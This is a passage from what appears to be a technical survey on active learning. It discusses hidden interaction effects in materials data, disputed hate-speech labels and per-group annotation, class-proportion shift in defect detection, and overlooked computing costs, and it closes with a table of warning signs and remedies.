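Sevi and Laulainen (2026), in *Stable but Hidden*, analysed this problem for materials made from several elements. Researchers may have measured many mixtures that contain element A or element B but none that contain both. Let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be the amounts of the two elements, and let $g$ be any function that fits the measurements. Then

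$$g(x) + \lambda\, x_A x_B$$

fits them equally well for every $\lambda$, because $x_A x_B$ is zero unless both elements are present. If the true $\lambda$ could be either $\Lambda$ or $-\Lambda$, the worst-case squared error on joint mixtures is at least $\Lambda^2\,\mathbb{E}[(x_A x_B)^2]$, no matter how many separate measurements there are. In the researchers' simulation the expectation is 0.214, so $\Lambda = 2$ gives an error of at least 0.86. Several models that all leave out the extra term would agree perfectly and be wrong together.

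They then asked whether disagreement can at least show where the gap is most serious. Their data covered catalysts from four six-element systems, giving 60 pairs of elements. For each pair, they trained models only on mixtures that did not contain both elements and measured the error on mixtures that did. At first, disagreement among seven models seemed to predict this error well (correlation 0.62, 90% interval 0.37 to 0.79).

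Three of the seven models were of the same types as those whose errors defined a pair's difficulty, so an odd prediction from one of them could raise both disagreement and difficulty. When Sevi and Laulainen used different models for the two measurements, the correlation fell to 0.043, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.49. They note that an interval this wide does not rule out an effect. The two sets of models also still overlapped, since both included Gaussian processes, a flexible type of regression.

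Disagreement predicted difficulty less well in a stricter check, which fitted the relationship between them on three of the systems and tested it on the fourth. The median $R^2$ was −0.53, so the predictions were worse than giving every pair the fourth system's average difficulty. Distance from the training data and the uncertainty of a single Gaussian process also failed to transfer between systems.

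A small number of joint measurements helped more. With 20 chosen at random per pair, about 3% of those available, the ranking of pairs carried over to a new system with a correlation of up to 0.54, but the size of the errors remained hard to predict. Uncertainty was also useful for choosing among joint mixtures once they were available to measure, so the failure was in identifying which gaps mattered before any measurements had been made inside them.

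The models in these experiments predict continuous properties of materials, so the results are only indirect evidence about groups in classification. But several rules can also fit the data equally well in classification, so someone has to add new examples to the pool. To check for a missing group, a person can annotate the suspected attribute in a random sample. If none of 300 examples belongs to the group, its share of the pool is below 1% with 95% confidence. This works only for attributes that someone has thought to check.

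### Labels that people dispute

Disagreement between people is separate from disagreement between models. Two models can differ on a photograph that every annotator would label the same way, and they can agree on a comment that divides the annotators. Both kinds can also occur on the same comment, as when the learner queries it because its models differ, the annotators split two to one, and the training set records only the majority's answer.

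Suppose 20% of annotators belong to a community that considers a certain comment hateful, and nobody else does. A majority vote would label it hateful 10% of the time with three random annotators and 6% of the time with five. Extra annotators reduce the effect of careless mistakes, but they also make the label less likely to reflect the community's view. If the learner queried the comment to find out how its models handle hatred against that community, the label will usually train them to treat the comment as harmless.

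Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, examined HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts that three annotators each marked as hate speech, offensive or normal. The annotators were not unanimous on 48.7% of the training posts. Of the 950 disputed posts in the test set, 405 (42.6%) divided them only over whether the post was hateful or offensive. The researchers trained BERT with three kinds of label:

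| Training labels | Accuracy on unanimous posts | Accuracy on disputed posts | Accuracy on disputed offensive posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80.1% | 57.9% | 45.4% |
| Share of votes for each label | 80.2% | 57.7% | 46.2% |
| Separate output for each annotator | 82.6% | 54.5% | 24.5% |

Neither alternative to the majority vote meaningfully improved accuracy on disputed posts. Keeping the annotators separate made the model less confident in its mistakes on posts between hateful and offensive, with an average confidence of 50% instead of 71%. However, accuracy is a poor measure here because it compares each prediction with a single label, so a model that reproduced the minority's view would score as wrong. The researchers also averaged the separate outputs to get a prediction, which can hide the minority's view again.

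Many of these disputes do not look like carelessness. Annotators also highlighted the words that justified their choice, and in 58% of the pairs who disagreed over hateful versus offensive, the highlighted words overlapped by more than half. HateXplain has no information about the annotators' backgrounds, so the study cannot show whether the disputes tended to be between members of different communities.

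With such information, a model can estimate a separate label for each group of annotators. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) assumes that each annotator either gives their group's true view or, with a probability specific to that annotator, answers without regard to it. Its Bayesian model estimates these probabilities together with one label per group. Consistent differences between groups remain in the data, while unreliable annotators' labels count for less.

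Ivey and colleagues simulated 150 annotators, 20% of them from a minority, with five annotations per item. NUTMEG's estimates of each annotator's reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for an older method that assumes one correct label. NUTMEG also recovered most of the minority's labels, although less accurately than the majority's. With five random annotators, a third of items would have no minority annotator. The simulated annotators matched NUTMEG's assumptions exactly, which favours it, but Ivey and colleagues also report better results from classifiers trained on real data processed with NUTMEG.

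For active learning, this means recruiting annotators from the relevant communities to label the queried examples and keeping each annotator's answer, which makes each query more expensive. The designers must also decide whose judgement the classifier should follow when the groups' labels differ, because a selection rule cannot determine this.

### Changed class proportions

A learner can choose good examples from its pool and still face a different mix of classes once deployed. Factories often store mainly pictures of defective products, while most products on the line are sound. Combes, Coeurjolly and Derville (2026), in *Active Learning under Simulated Class Imbalance and Label Shift*, simulated this mismatch with pictures of potato leaves and steel plates, in which a model had to mark the damaged pixels. They varied the share of images with defects from 5% to 100%, separately in the pool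 and the test set, and repeated each setting 15 times.

The mismatch lowered scores by a similar amount for every selection rule, and the ranking of the rules stayed much the same. With potato leaves, moving from a pool with 50% defective images to a test set with 5% reduced the F1 score by up to 20.2% for entropy and 19.5% for random choice. When the pool contained only defective images, the losses were 51.6% and 50.2%. A test set with more defects than the pool caused almost no loss.

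Some of this loss arises because the F1 score depends on how common defects are. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of defects and raises a false alarm on 5% of sound items. Its F1 score is 92% if half of the items are defective but 63% if only 5% are, even though its accuracy on each class is the same. The lower scores therefore do not necessarily mean that the models got worse at recognising either class.

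The advantage over random choice depended mainly on how rare defects were in the pool. On the potato leaves, entropy improved the F1 score by 0.34 when 5% of the pool was defective and by 0.01 when all of it was. *Galaxy*, a rule designed for imbalanced data, did worse than random choice in half of the settings. None of the four rules compares models, so the experiments did not test whether disagreement would keep its place in the ranking. Combes and colleagues recommend changing which images the factory stores, or correcting the model's predictions for the new proportions, instead of looking for a better selection rule.

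### Costs that the label count leaves out

Plots of accuracy against the number of queries leave out computing time and the time annotators spend waiting. Khosla and colleagues report the computing time for ten rounds on one Nvidia V100 processor. Random choice, least confidence and margin took 3.5 hours, LHD 4.8, CoreSet 5.5 and BADGE 6.0. With the extra training on unlabelled images, the times rose to between 15.5 and 21.5 hours. With a method such as AL-STD, annotators may also have to wait for two models to finish training before starting the next batch.

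Tuning can require more labels than the queries do. On CelebA, SELF queried at most 500 labels, but its tuning used about 9,900 portraits with both class and group labels.

These studies also provide little evidence about costs in real use. The main tests of AL-STD, SELF and DivDis, including the medical ones, simulated the annotator with existing labels, as did the experiments by Khosla, Karamcheti, Snijders, Combes and their colleagues. None followed a hospital, factory or moderation team that paid for labels chosen by disagreement and then measured accuracy on rare groups in daily work.

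### Warning signs and remedies

The table also includes two problems in building the second model: a seed set with too few minority examples, and two models that share a shortcut.

| Condition | Sign to look for | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy or unlearnable examples | Queries pile up on unreadable or ambiguous items, and accuracy is no better than with random queries | Choose more varied batches; filter candidates, but inspect the rejected ones for rare groups |
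| Wrong labels | A second annotator often contradicts the first | Label doubtful examples again; clean labels by comparing neighbours, with a check on rare groups |
| Group missing from the pool | A random sample contains no examples of a plausible combination of class and attribute | Collect new examples of that combination |
| Too few minority examples in the seed set | The second model changes greatly when one or two examples change | Add minority examples before the first round, or start with random queries |
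| Both models use the same shortcut | They agree on almost everything, including examples that contradict the shortcut | Train the second model to differ, or start from another pretrained network |
| Disputed labels | Annotators split consistently, especially along community lines | Keep individual answers; recruit annotators from the communities concerned; estimate a label for each group |
| Changed class proportions | Classes are much rarer or more common in use than in the pool | Change how the pool is collected, or correct predictions for the new proportions |
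| Hidden costs | Computing time, waiting time or labels for tuning exceed the savings on queries | Fix the settings in advance; compare methods at equal total cost, with random choice as a baseline |
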